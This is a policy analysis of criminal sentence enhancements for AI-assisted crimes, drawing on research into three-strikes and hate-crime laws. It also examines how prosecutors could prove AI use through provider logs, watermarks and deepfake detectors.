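| Doubled sentence | 8 years | 14 years | 6 years |
| Third strike | 25 years to life | 25 years to life | None |
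| Two-year add-on | 6 years | 9 years | 3 years |

In this example, at least, a burglar with two strikes who finds the owner at home faces no additional prison time for threatening her and taking her jewelry. Before the three-strikes law, the threat could have added three years to his sentence.

Iyengar (2008), in *I'd Rather Be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb*, used arrest records from Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco to estimate the effects of California's three-strikes law. She estimated that after the law passed, people with one strike became 18 percent less likely to reoffend within two years of release, and people with two strikes 28 percent less likely. But among people with two strikes who did reoffend, the share who chose a violent crime rose by 9 or 10 percentage points, with more robberies and fewer burglaries and thefts. Murder did not increase, which she attributed to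 the death penalty being a harsher punishment than a third-strike sentence.

The rising share of violence doesn't necessarily mean that anyone switched to violent crime. Imagine a group of offenders who commit 100 crimes, 30 of them violent. If a law prevents 20 thefts and nothing else, violent crimes rise from 30 to 37.5 percent of the total, although their number hasn't changed. Iyengar acknowledged this explanation and could not fully rule it out. As evidence that some people had switched, she pointed out that rape charges more often came with charges for burglary or theft. Even by her estimates, violent crime fell overall. She calculated that the law prevented 74,000 violent crimes a year by keeping people out of crime, and caused 21,000 by making the remaining offenders more violent.

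Iyengar also found that some offenders seemed to have left the state. Among people who reoffended, the share who did so outside California rose by 6 percentage points for those with one strike and 8.5 points for those with two. Their most common destinations were Nevada, which seldom used its own three-strikes law, and Arizona, which had none. She estimated that California had pushed 50,000 crimes into other states. This result has the same weakness as the one on violence, because if people commit fewer crimes in California, the share they commit elsewhere rises even if nobody moves. But California's records miss many crimes committed in other states, so the true number could be higher than her estimate.

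Iyengar also seems to have misread the law, which is a more basic problem. Her method compares people who committed the same crimes in a different order. In her example, one man commits a theft and then a burglary, and another commits the burglary first. She assumed that every felony after a first strike counts as another strike, which would give the man who began with burglary two strikes and the other man one. But as Bird and colleagues explain, only serious or violent felonies count as earlier strikes, and ordinary theft is neither. Both men therefore have one strike and face the same penalty for their next crime. If the order made no difference to the punishment, it is unclear what her comparison measured. The theory of marginal deterrence may still be right, but her study is poor evidence for it.

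### Did the laws cost lives?

Marvell and Moody (2001) argued in *The Lethal Effects of Three-Strikes Laws* that the laws could increase murders, because a robber who already faces life in prison may kill his victim or a witness to avoid arrest. Killing would usually be a mistake, since the police solved 66 percent of murders in 1997 but only 26 percent of reported robberies. But murder is so much rarer than other violent crimes that one additional killing for every thousand violent crimes would raise the number of murders by about 17 percent.

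Using data on all 50 states from 1970 to 1998, Marvell and Moody estimated that three-strikes laws increased homicides by 10 to 12 percent in the short term and 23 to 29 percent in the long term. Other crimes changed much less, so a general rise in crime doesn't explain the result. Kovandzic and colleagues found similar increases in homicide across 188 cities, of 13 to 14 percent at first and 16 to 24 percent later. The two studies cover mostly the same laws and years, so they don't independently confirm each other.

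If fear of a third strike was driving offenders to kill witnesses, homicide should have risen most in California, where the threat was most real. But California's estimated change, between −3 and +3 percent, was the smallest of the 24 states. Many states with much larger increases had hardly used their laws. Marvell and Moody suggested that in California, deterrence and confinement had prevented enough murders to offset the additional ones. That is possible, but it would mean that Maryland's law, which was almost never used, frightened people into committing murder without deterring them from robbery.

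A more mundane explanation is that homicide fell unusually fast in some of the states without three-strikes laws. In New York it fell by 62 percent between 1993 and 1998, and leaving New York out reduces the estimated short-term increase to 7 or 8 percent. Marvell and Moody also counted all homicides together, though separate figures for killings of witnesses and robbery victims would have been a much better test of their theory.

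### If every use of AI costs the same

A third strike erased the difference in punishment between burglary and robbery. A flat two-year add-on for using AI would keep that difference, but it would treat minor and serious uses of AI alike. For example, a man might write to a pensioner about a made-up debt and have a chatbot correct his spelling. Under a law that covers any use of AI, he would already face the two extra years. Cloning her grandson's voice to make the story more convincing would not increase the add-on, so it gives him no reason to stop at the letter. The sentence for the fraud itself would still rise with the amount he stole, which gives him some reason for restraint.

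Minimum sentences are worse in this respect. The two-year minimum in Georgia's SB 9 would have imposed two years for both a small fraud that would otherwise bring probation and a larger one that would otherwise bring 18 months, so someone choosing between them would have faced no extra penalty for the larger one. A proportional increase, such as Brazil's increase of one half, avoids this problem because it widens the gap between the sentences for lesser and greater crimes.

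These perverse incentives affect only people who know the rules. A fraudster who doesn't know that using AI adds to his sentence won't reason that, because he has already used a chatbot, he may as well clone a voice too.

State AI laws could also push crime into other states more easily than three-strikes laws did. A burglar who wanted to avoid California's law had to move to Nevada or Arizona, but someone running phone scams from outside Georgia could avoid a Georgia law by not calling people in that state.

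The favorable findings on three strikes are a poor guide to how well a modest sentence increase for using AI would deter people. People with two strikes in Helland and Tabarrok's study faced roughly 17 more years in prison for another felony, and they had every reason to know this because they had been through the courts at least twice. A first-time fraudster at offense level 18 would face six to eight more months under a two-level increase, and would probably learn of it only after his arrest.

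The disappointing findings don't settle the question either, because most people facing a third strike would have gone to prison anyway. If Nagin is right about short prison terms, an add-on that turned probation into a few months in prison might deter more people per month of added time than California's law did, provided they knew about it.

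## What do hate-crime laws show about enhancements that are hard to prove?

A hate-crime enhancement is much harder to prove than a third strike, because it depends on why the defendant chose his victim rather than on a criminal record that a court can look up. In England and Wales in 2015–16, only about 4 percent of hate crimes reported to the police led to a longer sentence for hostility. There is also little evidence that these laws deter anyone, partly because better reporting can make recorded hate crime rise while actual hate crime falls. AI use may be easier to prove than hatred, but an AI enhancement would face several of the same problems.

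### A crime plus a disputed fact

A hate crime has two parts, according to *Hate Crime Regulation and Challenges* (2024), a legal review. The offender does something that is already criminal, such as assault or vandalism, and purposefully selects the victim because of race, religion, disability or a similar characteristic. An AI enhancement would have the same structure, with the use of AI as the second part. A prosecutor can win a conviction for assault without proving bias, or for fraud without proving that the offender used AI, so proving the extra fact is optional.

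American hate-crime laws define the extra fact in two ways. *Hate Crime*, by Dharmapala, Garoupa and McAdams, distinguishes laws that require hatred of a group from laws that require only that the offender chose the victim for belonging to it. A mugger who robs only immigrants because he expects them not to call the police would fall under the second type but not the first. The federal sentencing guidelines use the second type and add three offense levels. *Revisiting Hate Crimes Enhancements in the Shadow of Mass Incarceration* (2020) cites a count of 37 states with at least one law that increases penalties for hate crimes. New Jersey's hate-crime enhancement led to *Apprendi v. New Jersey*, the Supreme Court case about which facts a jury must find.

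Hate-crime laws are an imperfect comparison because hatred is a state of mind, while using a voice-cloning program is an act. Software can leave files and payment records, but prosecutors usually have to infer hatred from an offender's words. However, a bigoted attacker often shouts his motive at the victim, while a scammer using a cloned voice has to hide the cloning. The narrower AI laws also require proof of more than AI use. An Italian judge has to decide whether the AI was "insidious" or made the consequences worse, and lawyers can dispute that as easily as motive.

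### From incident to sentence

Police learned of about 44 percent of hate crimes in the US between 2010 and 2019, according to the national victim survey cited in *The Conundrums of Hate Crime Prevention* (Sinnar, 2023).

Most hate crimes that do reach the police never appear in the national count. Scheuerman and colleagues (2020) cite a survey estimate of more than 45,000 hate crimes over sexual orientation in 2015, about 22 percent of the total, which implies roughly 205,000 hate crimes that year. The FBI's database holds about 220,000 incidents from 1991 to 2021, according to *Hate speech and hate crimes* (2023). Some victims in the survey may have misjudged the offender's motive, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. *The shadow of fear*, a study of stress among targeted groups, notes that state and local police do not have to report to the FBI, and that officers may hesitate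 to call a crime biased when accounts conflict or they lack the resources to investigate.

The best American figures on how prosecutors handle hate-crime suspects come from a Bureau of Justice Statistics report, *Federal Hate Crime Prosecutions, 2005–19* (Motivans, 2021). Federal prosecutors concluded investigations of 1,878 suspects in those 15 years and declined to prosecute 82 percent of them. The most common reason was insufficient evidence, which accounted for 49 percent of these refusals in 2005–09 and 63 percent in 2015–19. Other reasons included federal priorities and another jurisdiction's authority over the suspect, so some of these people may have faced state charges.

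Courts convicted 284 of the 310 defendants whom prosecutors did take to court, and 85 percent of those convicted went to prison, for an average of seven and a half years. Federal hate-crime law therefore combines heavy sentences with a low overall chance of receiving one, and most deterrence research suggests that this combination deters crime poorly.

These federal laws create separate offences, not enhancements, and "insufficient evidence" could mean that nobody could identify the attacker. Still, the difference in prosecution rates between two of the laws suggests that having to prove an extra fact makes prosecution harder. Under an older statute, prosecutors must show both a biased motive and interference with a listed activity, such as attending a public school. They prosecuted 10 percent of suspects under that statute and 18 percent under the Hate Crimes Prevention Act of 2009, which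 doesn't require proof of interference for racial attacks. However, the newer law does require bodily injury or an attempt to cause it with a dangerous weapon, so its cases may have been more serious and better documented.

The figures for England and Wales continue through sentencing. *Hate Crime and the Legal Process* (Walters, Wiedlitzka and colleagues, 2018) combined survey, police and prosecution data for 2015–16.

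| Stage | Number | Share of reported crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to police (survey estimate) | 110,160 | 100% |
| Recorded by police as hate crimes | 62,518 | 57% |
| Prosecuted | 15,442 | 14% |
| Convicted | 12,846 | 12% |
| Longer sentence announced for hostility | 4,342 | 4% |

Much of this loss would occur with any crime, because police fail to find offenders and victims withdraw. Only the last step concerns the enhancement itself. When prosecutors treated a case as a hate crime and won a conviction, they recorded a longer sentence for hostility only 34 percent of the time. Some judges may have added time that went unrecorded, but the figure leaves out hate crimes that prosecutors never identified as such.

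If q, the chance that prosecutors charge and prove the extra fact, were also 34 percent for crimes committed with AI, a seven-month enhancement would add about a week to the expected penalty instead of 21 days.

English law does not require proof of motive in every case. Prosecutors can instead show that the offender demonstrated hostility, for example by using a racial slur during an attack. But Walters's *A new Hate Crime Act is needed to address vast 'justice gap'* reports that some judges did not want to count words spoken in the heat of the moment, and that lawyers saw the same reluctance in juries. Some legal professionals did not know about the sentencing provisions for disability, sexual orientation and transgender identity. Those who applied an increase calculated it in different ways, adding from 20 to 100 percent.

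This weakens the argument that an AI enhancement would work better because it concerns conduct rather than motive. Even if a prosecutor proved that a defendant had used a chatbot, the judge might see no reason to add time for it.

Later English figures suggest that the problem got worse. Liberty Investigates' *Victims 'being failed' as police resolve fewer hate crimes* found that reports doubled between 2015 and 2020 while police resolved fewer cases. Greater Manchester Police took action against suspects in 950 cases in 2020, down from 1,376. In West Yorkshire, cases closed because the victim withdrew rose from 556 to 2,733, even though the region's police commissioner had made hate crime a priority.

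### What prosecutors say

Prosecutors tend to file hate-crime charges when the evidence is blatant. McPhail and Jenness interviewed 16 prosecutors for a study published in 2005. According to the summary in *A higher bar* (King and Kutateladze, 2024), the prosecutors used these charges mainly when someone had been injured and the offender had clearly spoken or written slurs. They were willing to listen to advocacy groups but did not think outside pressure affected their decisions.

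King and Kutateladze examined Miami-Dade County, where prosecutors had handled only 23 completed hate-crime cases involving adults in 15 years. They read the case files and interviewed ten people, including detectives, prosecutors and victim-support staff. Florida law increases the penalty if the crime "evidences prejudice", even if prejudice wasn't the only motive. But detectives usually spoke as if it had to be the only motive, and one victim-support worker said a hate crime had to be "100% identified". Prosecutors knew the law better but expected juries to make the same mistake, so they too waited for cases in which prejudice was the only motive.

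King and Kutateladze call this "evidentiary inflation", meaning that officials demand more proof than the statute requires. It could easily happen with AI. Even if a law covered any use of AI in a crime, an officer might record it only when the whole scheme depended on it. That would spare people who used a chatbot to correct their spelling, but offenders could learn little about their actual risk from reading the law.

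Police and prosecutors in Miami also expected each other to look for the motive. Detectives sent recordings to the prosecutors and assumed the prosecutors would investigate further. Prosecutors relied on the police to flag the case, and described their office's routine as "assembly line filing". In the 23 cases, no one later added the enhancement because of new evidence. If the officer who takes a fraud report doesn't ask about AI, a busy prosecutor who can already prove the fraud is unlikely to ask whether AI was used.

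Charging also depends on who the prosecutor is. *Sometimes It's Personal*, a study of California prosecutors, distinguishes those who focus on the law and the odds of winning from those who are more likely to file a case that interests or outrages them. Two offenders with the same motive may therefore face different charges, and this discretion may also affect racial groups unequally.

One finding from Miami is more favorable to enhancements. Prosecutors there said they did not drop the enhancement in exchange for a guilty plea, and the case files supported this. Most defendants who faced it pleaded guilty anyway, perhaps because it made their lawyers more worried about a trial. But prosecutors had selected these cases for their strength, and ten interviews in one county can't establish how offices elsewhere behave.

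Local prosecutors may be even less inclined to add an AI enhancement to telephone scams. In a 2001 national survey that King and Kutateladze cite, only 20 percent of prosecutors' districts had prosecuted any hate crime that year. Telemarketing fraud was one of two categories with a lower percentage.

### Have the laws reduced hate crime?

Very few studies have tried to measure the effect of hate-crime laws on hate crime, and none of the main results isolates the effect of a longer sentence. The most relevant study, Levy and Levy's *When love meets hate*, compared US states between 2000 and 2012. It found that hate-crime and employment-discrimination laws covering sexual orientation reduced reported hate crimes against gay and lesbian people over time. However, reports rose in the first years after states passed such laws, and the benefit became statistically significant only after a state's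 second law. Attitudes may have been improving anyway in states that passed two such laws, and the study could not account for every difference of this kind.

Haas, in *Panic at the Courtroom*, studied a related reform, state bans on the "panic" defence, in which a violent offender claims to have lost control on learning that the victim was gay or transgender. Comparing states that passed bans at different times, Haas estimated that the bans reduced hate crimes over sexual orientation or gender identity by 0.13 per 100,000 inhabitants, with the effect growing gradually. This is evidence that changes in criminal law can affect crime, but a ban raises the chance of a serious conviction as well as the sentence. It also signals to the public that the excuse is unacceptable, and the data can't separate these effects.

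*State-Level Policy Environments, Discrimination, and Victimization among Sexual and Gender Minority People* compared recent changes in state policy with people's own reports of victimization in the past year and found no relationship in any group. The study combined many kinds of policy, so the less relevant ones could have hidden a benefit from hate-crime laws.

The early rise in Levy and Levy's figures may reflect the reporting problem that Marvell and Moody raised about gun laws. Suppose a state has 1,000 hate crimes a year and 400 of them enter police records. A new law deters 100 crimes, but it also leads more victims to come forward and more officers to record a motive, so half of the remaining 900 enter the records. Recorded hate crime rises 12.5 percent, from 400 to 450, although actual hate crime has fallen 10 percent.

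This worry is realistic because legislatures often change reporting and punishment together. *Hate crimes against LGBT people*, an analysis of US survey data, explains that hate-crime laws commonly take two forms, one requiring police to identify and report the crimes and the other adding punishment.

Victim surveys help because they include crimes that nobody reported. Crest Advisory, a British consultancy, notes that changes in reporting or police recording don't affect the Crime Survey for England and Wales. But the survey picks up so few hate crimes that statisticians have to combine two or three years of answers, which makes it hard to tell whether a change began with a particular law.

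Even a large victim survey would not reliably measure AI crime, because victims of a cloned voice may not know that AI was used, whereas victims of a racist attack usually heard the slur. After an AI enhancement passed, recorded AI crime would probably rise regardless of what offenders did, because police would start asking about AI and people would become more aware of it. Researchers would do better to measure all impersonation fraud, with or without AI, and compare places with and without the law. They could then also see whether offenders had merely changed tools.

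### When is a longer sentence worth its cost?

In *Penalty Enhancement for Hate Crimes*, Dharmapala and Garoupa (2002) asked when a hate crime should carry a longer sentence even if it hurts the victim no more than other crimes do. They started from Becker's model, in which an offender commits a crime if the gain exceeds the expected penalty. They extended it to two groups of victims, A and B, and assumed that some offenders are biased and gain more from attacking a member of B.

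Let F(b) be the share of potential offenders who would gain less than b, and f(b) the density of those who would gain almost exactly b. If society gives the same weight to offenders' gains from both types of crime, the penalty should be higher for biased attacks on B when, for values of b near the expected penalty,

(1 − F_A(b)) / f_A(b) > (1 − F_B(b)) / f_B(b)

The top of each fraction represents people who commit the crime anyway, whom the state must pay to punish for longer, and the bottom represents people whom a slightly higher penalty would deter. Suppose a small increase in the penalty prevents 50 ordinary assaults while 1,000 still happen, and the same increase prevents 20 hate crimes while 200 still happen. The state then punishes 20 people for longer for each ordinary assault it prevents, and 10 for each hate crime it prevents.

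Dharmapala and Garoupa expect racial minorities to meet this condition, because long-standing prejudice creates many potential offenders whom a higher penalty could deter. That is plausible, but they did not measure it, and nobody has measured it for AI. A higher penalty might deter many offenders if AI mainly attracts curious novices with little commitment to crime, but it would deter almost none if most of the damage comes from organized groups abroad who expect never to be tried in an American court.

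Their other argument is that longer sentences can have value beyond the crimes they prevent if they make potential victims less afraid. People who fear attack may avoid members of another group and lose jobs, customers or friendships as a result. One person's caution may also just shift the attack to someone less careful.

This is one of the better arguments for punishing voice cloning more heavily. A grandmother who can no longer trust her grandson's voice may hang up when he really needs help, even if her family has never been scammed. But a law against impersonating a relative would address that harm without requiring proof that AI was used, and a longer sentence would restore her trust only if it noticeably reduced the number of fake calls.

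In the model, a court can determine whether a crime was biased, but the attrition figures show how often courts do not do so in practice. A low q mostly makes an enhancement weak. It does not necessarily make it wasteful, because the state pays for extra prison time only when it proves the extra fact. A legislature could compensate by making the add-on longer, but then a few unlucky offenders would serve very long terms while most got nothing extra. Dharmapala and Garoupa assume that each additional increase in punishment costs society more than the last, so this would be an expensive way to deter crime. Investigating the extra fact also costs money, even when the state fails to prove it.

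### Is condemnation enough?

Defenders of hate-crime laws can reply with Feinberg's point that punishment also expresses condemnation. The state uses these laws to tell victims, and everyone who shares the characteristic that made them a target, that it takes their side.

The US Supreme Court came close to this reasoning in *Wisconsin v. Mitchell*. The Los Angeles Times' *Court Upholds Harsher Terms for Hate Crimes* reports that a black man had received a doubled sentence for inciting the beating of a white youth. Wisconsin's highest court struck down the enhancement because it punished offensive thought. The US Supreme Court (1993) unanimously disagreed, holding that the law targeted conduct the First Amendment does not protect. It added that judges had long considered motive in sentencing, although they may not punish a defendant merely for abstract beliefs. The Court also found it too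 speculative that people would suppress bigoted opinions for fear that prosecutors would later use them as evidence.

The Court also accepted the state's view that biased crimes cause greater harm to individuals and society. Dharmapala and Garoupa cite a 2001 study in which victims of biased assaults suffered worse psychological effects than victims of similar assaults without a bias motive, but they also note that some legal scholars reject greater harm as a justification for longer sentences.

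It is also uncertain whether the message changes anything. Valcore (2016), in *Hate crime laws don't do enough to address bias*, compared newspaper coverage of gay men and lesbians in states with and without hate-crime protection for sexual orientation, and concluded that the laws had generally failed to reduce bias or raise the groups' status. Newspaper coverage is an indirect measure of bias and status, however. *Sexual orientation, crime victimization, and relationship to the offender* cites more encouraging research, which found fewer suicide attempts among sexual minorities in states whose hate-crime laws name them. Those states may be more welcoming in other ways, but if the laws contributed, they did some good whether or not they deterred attacks.

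An AI enhancement in an ordinary fraud case would be easier to defend on free-speech grounds than a hate-crime enhancement, because it punishes the use of a tool and not a belief. But it would be much harder to justify as a way of expressing condemnation. A racist attack also threatens other members of the victim's group, and a longer sentence condemns that threat. Using a chatbot to write a false invoice threatens no particular group and expresses no contempt beyond that of the fraud itself. The condemnation argument is stronger for sexual deepfakes and faked kidnappings, where the fake itself does the harm.

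Legislators who support longer sentences as a way to condemn crimes committed with AI should also say so when they propose the law. If they promise that longer sentences will reduce AI fraud, the public can fairly judge the law by how much fraud it prevents.

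## How would prosecutors prove that AI was used?

Prosecutors would usually prove AI use with records from the company that runs the AI service, or with files and payments that police find when they arrest somebody. Detection software makes too many mistakes to convince a jury by itself. How hard AI use is to prove also depends on how the law defines "using" AI. Under Georgia's definition a single prompt could be enough, whereas a narrower law would require proof that AI was central to the crime.

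### Who has to be convinced?

In the United States, prosecutors would have to meet one of two very different standards of proof, depending on the form of the AI enhancement. The rule for facts that raise a maximum sentence comes from *Apprendi*, a New Jersey hate-crime case the Supreme Court decided in 2000. SCOTUSblog's *Alleyne v. United States* explains it with a drug law that allows up to ten years for an ordinary sale and up to twenty for a large one. The jury has to determine beyond a reasonable doubt how much the defendant sold.

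The Court took longer to settle who must find the facts that trigger a mandatory minimum sentence. According to the Vera Institute of Justice's *Alleyne v. United States*, the Court decided in 2002 that judges could find these facts by a preponderance of the evidence, a lower standard that requires only that a fact be more likely true than not.

A 2013 gun case ended that practice. The jury's verdict against Allen Alleyne supported a sentence of five years to life. The judge then found it more likely than not that the gun had been "brandished", and imposed the seven-year minimum for brandishing. The U.S. Supreme Court recounts that Alleyne objected because the jury's verdict form showed no such finding. The Court held that because brandishing increased the penalty, the jury had to find it beyond a reasonable doubt, according to an extract from the Indiana Courts (2013).

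Georgia's SB 9 would have set minimum sentences, so prosecutors would have had to prove to a jury, beyond a reasonable doubt, that AI was used. For a two-level increase under the federal guidelines, a judge would only have to find that more likely than not. If the evidence makes it 80 percent likely that a scammer cloned a voice, the judge should add the two levels, but a jury should not find the cloning proved. Courts don't attach a number to reasonable doubt, but a one-in-five chance of being wrong is surely too high.

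The bill that senators introduced in the Georgia General Assembly would have split the trial into two stages. The jury would first have decided whether the defendant was guilty of the fraud or other crime, and the trial would then have restarted with new evidence about AI. The version that passed the Senate dropped the second stage. A single-stage trial costs less, but jurors might hear a great deal about deepfakes before deciding whether the defendant committed the crime.

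### What counts as using AI?

SB 9's broad definition covers anyone who is the "proximate cause" of an AI system's input or output, meaning anyone whose actions are linked to it closely enough for the law to hold them responsible.

The Senate may have accidentally stopped this definition from applying to the penalty. The Georgia General Assembly defined the phrase "use an artificial intelligence system", but the sentencing clause punishes a defendant who "utilized artificial intelligence". The defined phrase had appeared in the rules for the second trial stage, but the Senate deleted those rules. A defence lawyer could therefore argue that "utilized" has its ordinary meaning. A court might well reject this argument, but the parties would have to litigate it.

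Federal courts have argued for decades about what "use" means, because federal law adds at least five years to the sentence of anyone who "uses or carries" a gun during a violent or drug-trafficking crime. In *Smith v. United States* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that trading a gun for drugs counts as using it. Justice Scalia dissented, arguing that using a gun normally means using it as a weapon. Reading "use" his way would do little to narrow an AI law, because correcting a letter is a normal use of a chatbot.

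Two years later, in *Bailey v. United States* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court limited what counts as using a gun. Police had found cocaine in Roland Bailey's car and a loaded pistol in a bag in the locked trunk. In a companion case, they had found Candisha Robinson's unloaded pistol in a locked trunk in her bedroom closet, along with crack cocaine. A lower court held that both had used their guns because the guns were near the drugs and within reach. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that use requires "active employment" that makes the gun an "operative factor" in the crime. Showing, trading, firing or even mentioning a gun would count, but storing one nearby would not.

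By analogy, a fraudster with a chatbot on his phone has not used it in a fraud until he asks it for something that helps. But legislators can remove such a limit, as Congress did in 1998 when it extended the gun law to people who possess a gun "in furtherance of" the crime.

The most useful precedent concerns identity theft. David Dubin helped run a psychology practice that overstated an employee's qualifications in a bill to Medicaid, the public health insurance program. Medicaid reimbursed the practice $338. Because the bill contained the patient's Medicaid number, prosecutors also charged Dubin with aggravated identity theft, which adds a mandatory two years in prison. They argued that including the number counted as using it because it furthered the fraud.

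The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this reading in *Dubin v. United States* (2023). It noted that, under the government's theory, a waiter who charges a customer's card for filet mignon but serves a cheaper steak would be an identity thief. The Court held that misuse of the identity has to be "at the crux" of what makes the conduct criminal. Dubin had lied about the service, and the patient's number was only part of the paperwork. A pharmacist who opens a bank account in a patient's name would still be guilty, because the lie is about who is opening the account.

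The three approaches lead to different answers for three possible uses of AI. The third use involves an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision.

| Conduct | Georgia's definition | *Bailey*: active employment | *Dubin*: crux of the crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot corrects the spelling in a scam email | Yes | Possibly | No |
| A scammer clones a grandson's voice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
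| A scammer tells an agent to find victims and persuade them to pay | Yes | Yes | Probably |

The cloned voice is the clearest case because the scammer lies about who is calling. With the agent, Georgia's definition raises a question about causation. Suppose the agent uses a separate voice-cloning service without being told to. The scammer never typed anything into that service, so he would be the proximate cause of its output only if he could have foreseen what the agent would do. But the prosecutor could avoid the question, because the scammer's first instruction to the agent was itself an input to an AI system.

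Courts might not apply *Dubin* to an AI law. The justices relied heavily on that statute's title, "Aggravated identity theft", and on the neighbouring words "transfers" and "possesses". The fraud bill in the U.S. House of Representatives covers crimes committed "with the assistance of artificial intelligence", and assistance can be minor. Georgia's courts can also interpret their state's laws differently.

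Still, part of the reasoning would apply to an AI law. The justices were worried that everyday overbilling would make up most violations of a law against identity theft, and they refused to rely on prosecutors to use such a broad law responsibly. A law that added two years for any use of AI would soon raise the same concern, because AI is now built into email and office software.

Requiring AI to be at the crux of the crime would exclude the spell-checker, but it would give prosecutors more to prove.

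### What AI companies can hand over

The best evidence is usually the provider's log, which can include what a user typed, the AI's response and the time of each. If a scammer asked the AI for an email from a fake law firm at 10:05 and a victim received the same text at 10:20, it would be easy to persuade a jury that the scammer used AI to write it.

To get it, investigators need different legal papers for different data. OpenAI (2025) requires at least a subpoena before it gives US authorities account details, and a search warrant or its equivalent before it discloses what a user wrote or received. Police use of these powers has grown quickly, though from a very low base. The table combines figures from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, two earlier reports by OpenAI, and one by Anthropic.

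| Company and period | Requests for account data | Requests for content | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

The companies usually comply with requests for content. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 such requests, and Anthropic in response to both it received. They complied with a smaller share of requests for account data, 146 of 224 at OpenAI and 7 of 20 at Anthropic.

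These numbers are far smaller than the amount of suspected AI crime. At the pace of early 2026, OpenAI would receive about 290 content requests a year. Even if each concerned a different AI-assisted fraud, they would account for only about 1 percent of the 22,364 AI-related complaints the FBI received in 2025. This comparison overstates the gap because one request may cover a scammer with hundreds of victims, but many of the requests probably have nothing to do with fraud.

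Investigators also have to know which company to ask, and about which account. In October 2025, Forbes reported that Homeland Security investigators had obtained a warrant for a ChatGPT user's data while investigating child-abuse websites. They knew to ask OpenAI because the suspect had told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT and had shared some of his prompts. Most scammers will not reveal which AI they used.

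In another case from that month, federal prosecutors charged a man with starting the blaze that became the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. They cited a picture of a burning forest that he had asked ChatGPT to make months earlier, and a question he had typed on the night of the fire about whether someone is at fault if a cigarette starts one. He pleaded not guilty. The chatbot had no part in lighting the fire, and prosecutors used his chats much as they would use a diary or search history. For an AI enhancement, the chats would have to show that AI helped with the crime.

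Sometimes the AI company detects the misuse first. OpenAI banned accounts that it had linked to romance scams, and others that posed as law firms or US officials, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). But a ban isn't a prosecution, and OpenAI's records would cover only part of these schemes, because several of the users combined ChatGPT with other tools, including social media accounts.

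US law requires online providers to report child sexual abuse material when they find it. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 such reports to the national clearinghouse that passes them on to police. Providers have no general duty to report fraud, so police have to look for that evidence themselves.

Investigators may arrive too late to recover a suspect's chats. In 2025 OpenAI's usual practice was to erase chats within 30 days after a user deleted them, unless it had a legal or security reason to keep them. A US agency can ask a company to preserve an account's data for 90 days while it seeks a warrant. Anthropic received seven such requests in the second half of 2025, covering 29 accounts. But a request cannot recover data the company has already erased, so if a grandmother is too embarrassed to report a scam for two months, the prosecution may lose its best evidence.

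Even a complete log identifies only an account, which may be in a false name or shared by several people. If the offender ran an open-weight model on his own computer, no provider has a log.

### Devices, payments and confessions

A seized phone or laptop can fill some of these gaps. It may contain saved chats, the recording of the grandson used to make the clone, or the model itself. It also helps show who was typing. But police must first find the offender and his device, and then unlock it.

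Payment records are easier to obtain but show less. A monthly payment to a voice-cloning service proves that someone bought access to the tool, but having it available is not the same as using it, as with the pistol in Bailey's trunk. The payment is much more persuasive evidence of use if the subscription began the day before the first call.

Defendants may admit that they used AI, particularly as part of a guilty plea. Accomplices may also testify about it, though jurors have reason to be careful with a witness who expects a shorter sentence in return. A low-level member of a scam group may not know which software produced the voice used in the scam.

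### Marks in the file

Some AI tools mark what they produce. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI responds to concerns about Sora's alleged generation of dehumanising ICE raid videos*, OpenAI said that videos downloaded from Sora, its video generator, carried a visible moving watermark and C2PA metadata. C2PA is an industry standard for attaching a signed record of a file's origin. OpenAI also said it had internal systems to determine whether a video came from its tools.

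A valid signed record is good evidence that AI made a video, because genuine footage would rarely have one. It is weak evidence of who made the video, although a match in the company's internal system might lead investigators to an account and then to a warrant. A missing record proves almost nothing, because taking a screenshot or re-recording the video can remove it, and many tools never add one.

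### How good are detectors?

When logs, devices and marks all fail, a prosecutor may turn to software that estimates whether a file is synthetic. Its answer depends on how common synthetic files are in the first place, as well as on how good the detector is. Let b be the share of files that are synthetic, s the share of synthetic files that the detector catches, and a the share of genuine files that it wrongly flags. The chance that a flagged file really is synthetic is then

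P = (s × b) / (s × b + a × (1 − b))

Suppose police test 1,000 recordings, of which 200 are synthetic. A detector that catches 95 percent of the synthetic recordings flags 190. If it also wrongly flags 5 percent of the 800 genuine recordings, that adds 40. About 83 percent of the 230 flagged recordings are then synthetic. That would be enough for a judge applying the sentencing guidelines, but the roughly one-in-six chance of error is too high for a jury.

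The result changes dramatically under other assumptions.

| Synthetic share of files | Fakes caught | False alarms | Chance that a flagged file is synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 5% | 83% |
| 2% | 95% | 5% | 28% |
| 20% | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| 80% | 95% | 5% | 99% |

In the last row, other evidence, such as a payment to a cloning service, already makes AI use likely, and a detector can help a lot. It is far less useful for screening many ordinary recordings, as the second row shows.

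If a second detector with the same error rates also flagged the file, the probability that it was made with AI would rise from 83 percent to about 99 percent, but only if the two detectors' errors were independent. Detectors trained on similar examples will often misclassify the same file.

The 95 percent in this example is also generous. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested detectors on fakes that circulated online in 2024. On a standard measure of accuracy, leading open-source detectors scored 45 to 50 percent lower than on older test collections. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts. Generators have improved since then, and detectors presumably have too, so applying these figures to a case in 2026 would require new tests. Error rates may also differ between groups of people.

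AI use is even harder to prove in text. In 2023 OpenAI withdrew its detector for AI-written text, which had identified only 26 percent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human writing. If a fifth of the documents tested were AI-written, only about 42 percent of the flagged documents would have been AI-written.

Ordinary witnesses can't make up for this. *Deepfakes in Court*, a University of Chicago Legal Forum article, cites research concluding that people cannot detect deepfakes but think they can. The grandmother can honestly testify that the caller sounded exactly like her grandson, but a talented mimic might have fooled her too. Most people also don't record their phone calls, so there may be no recording to test.

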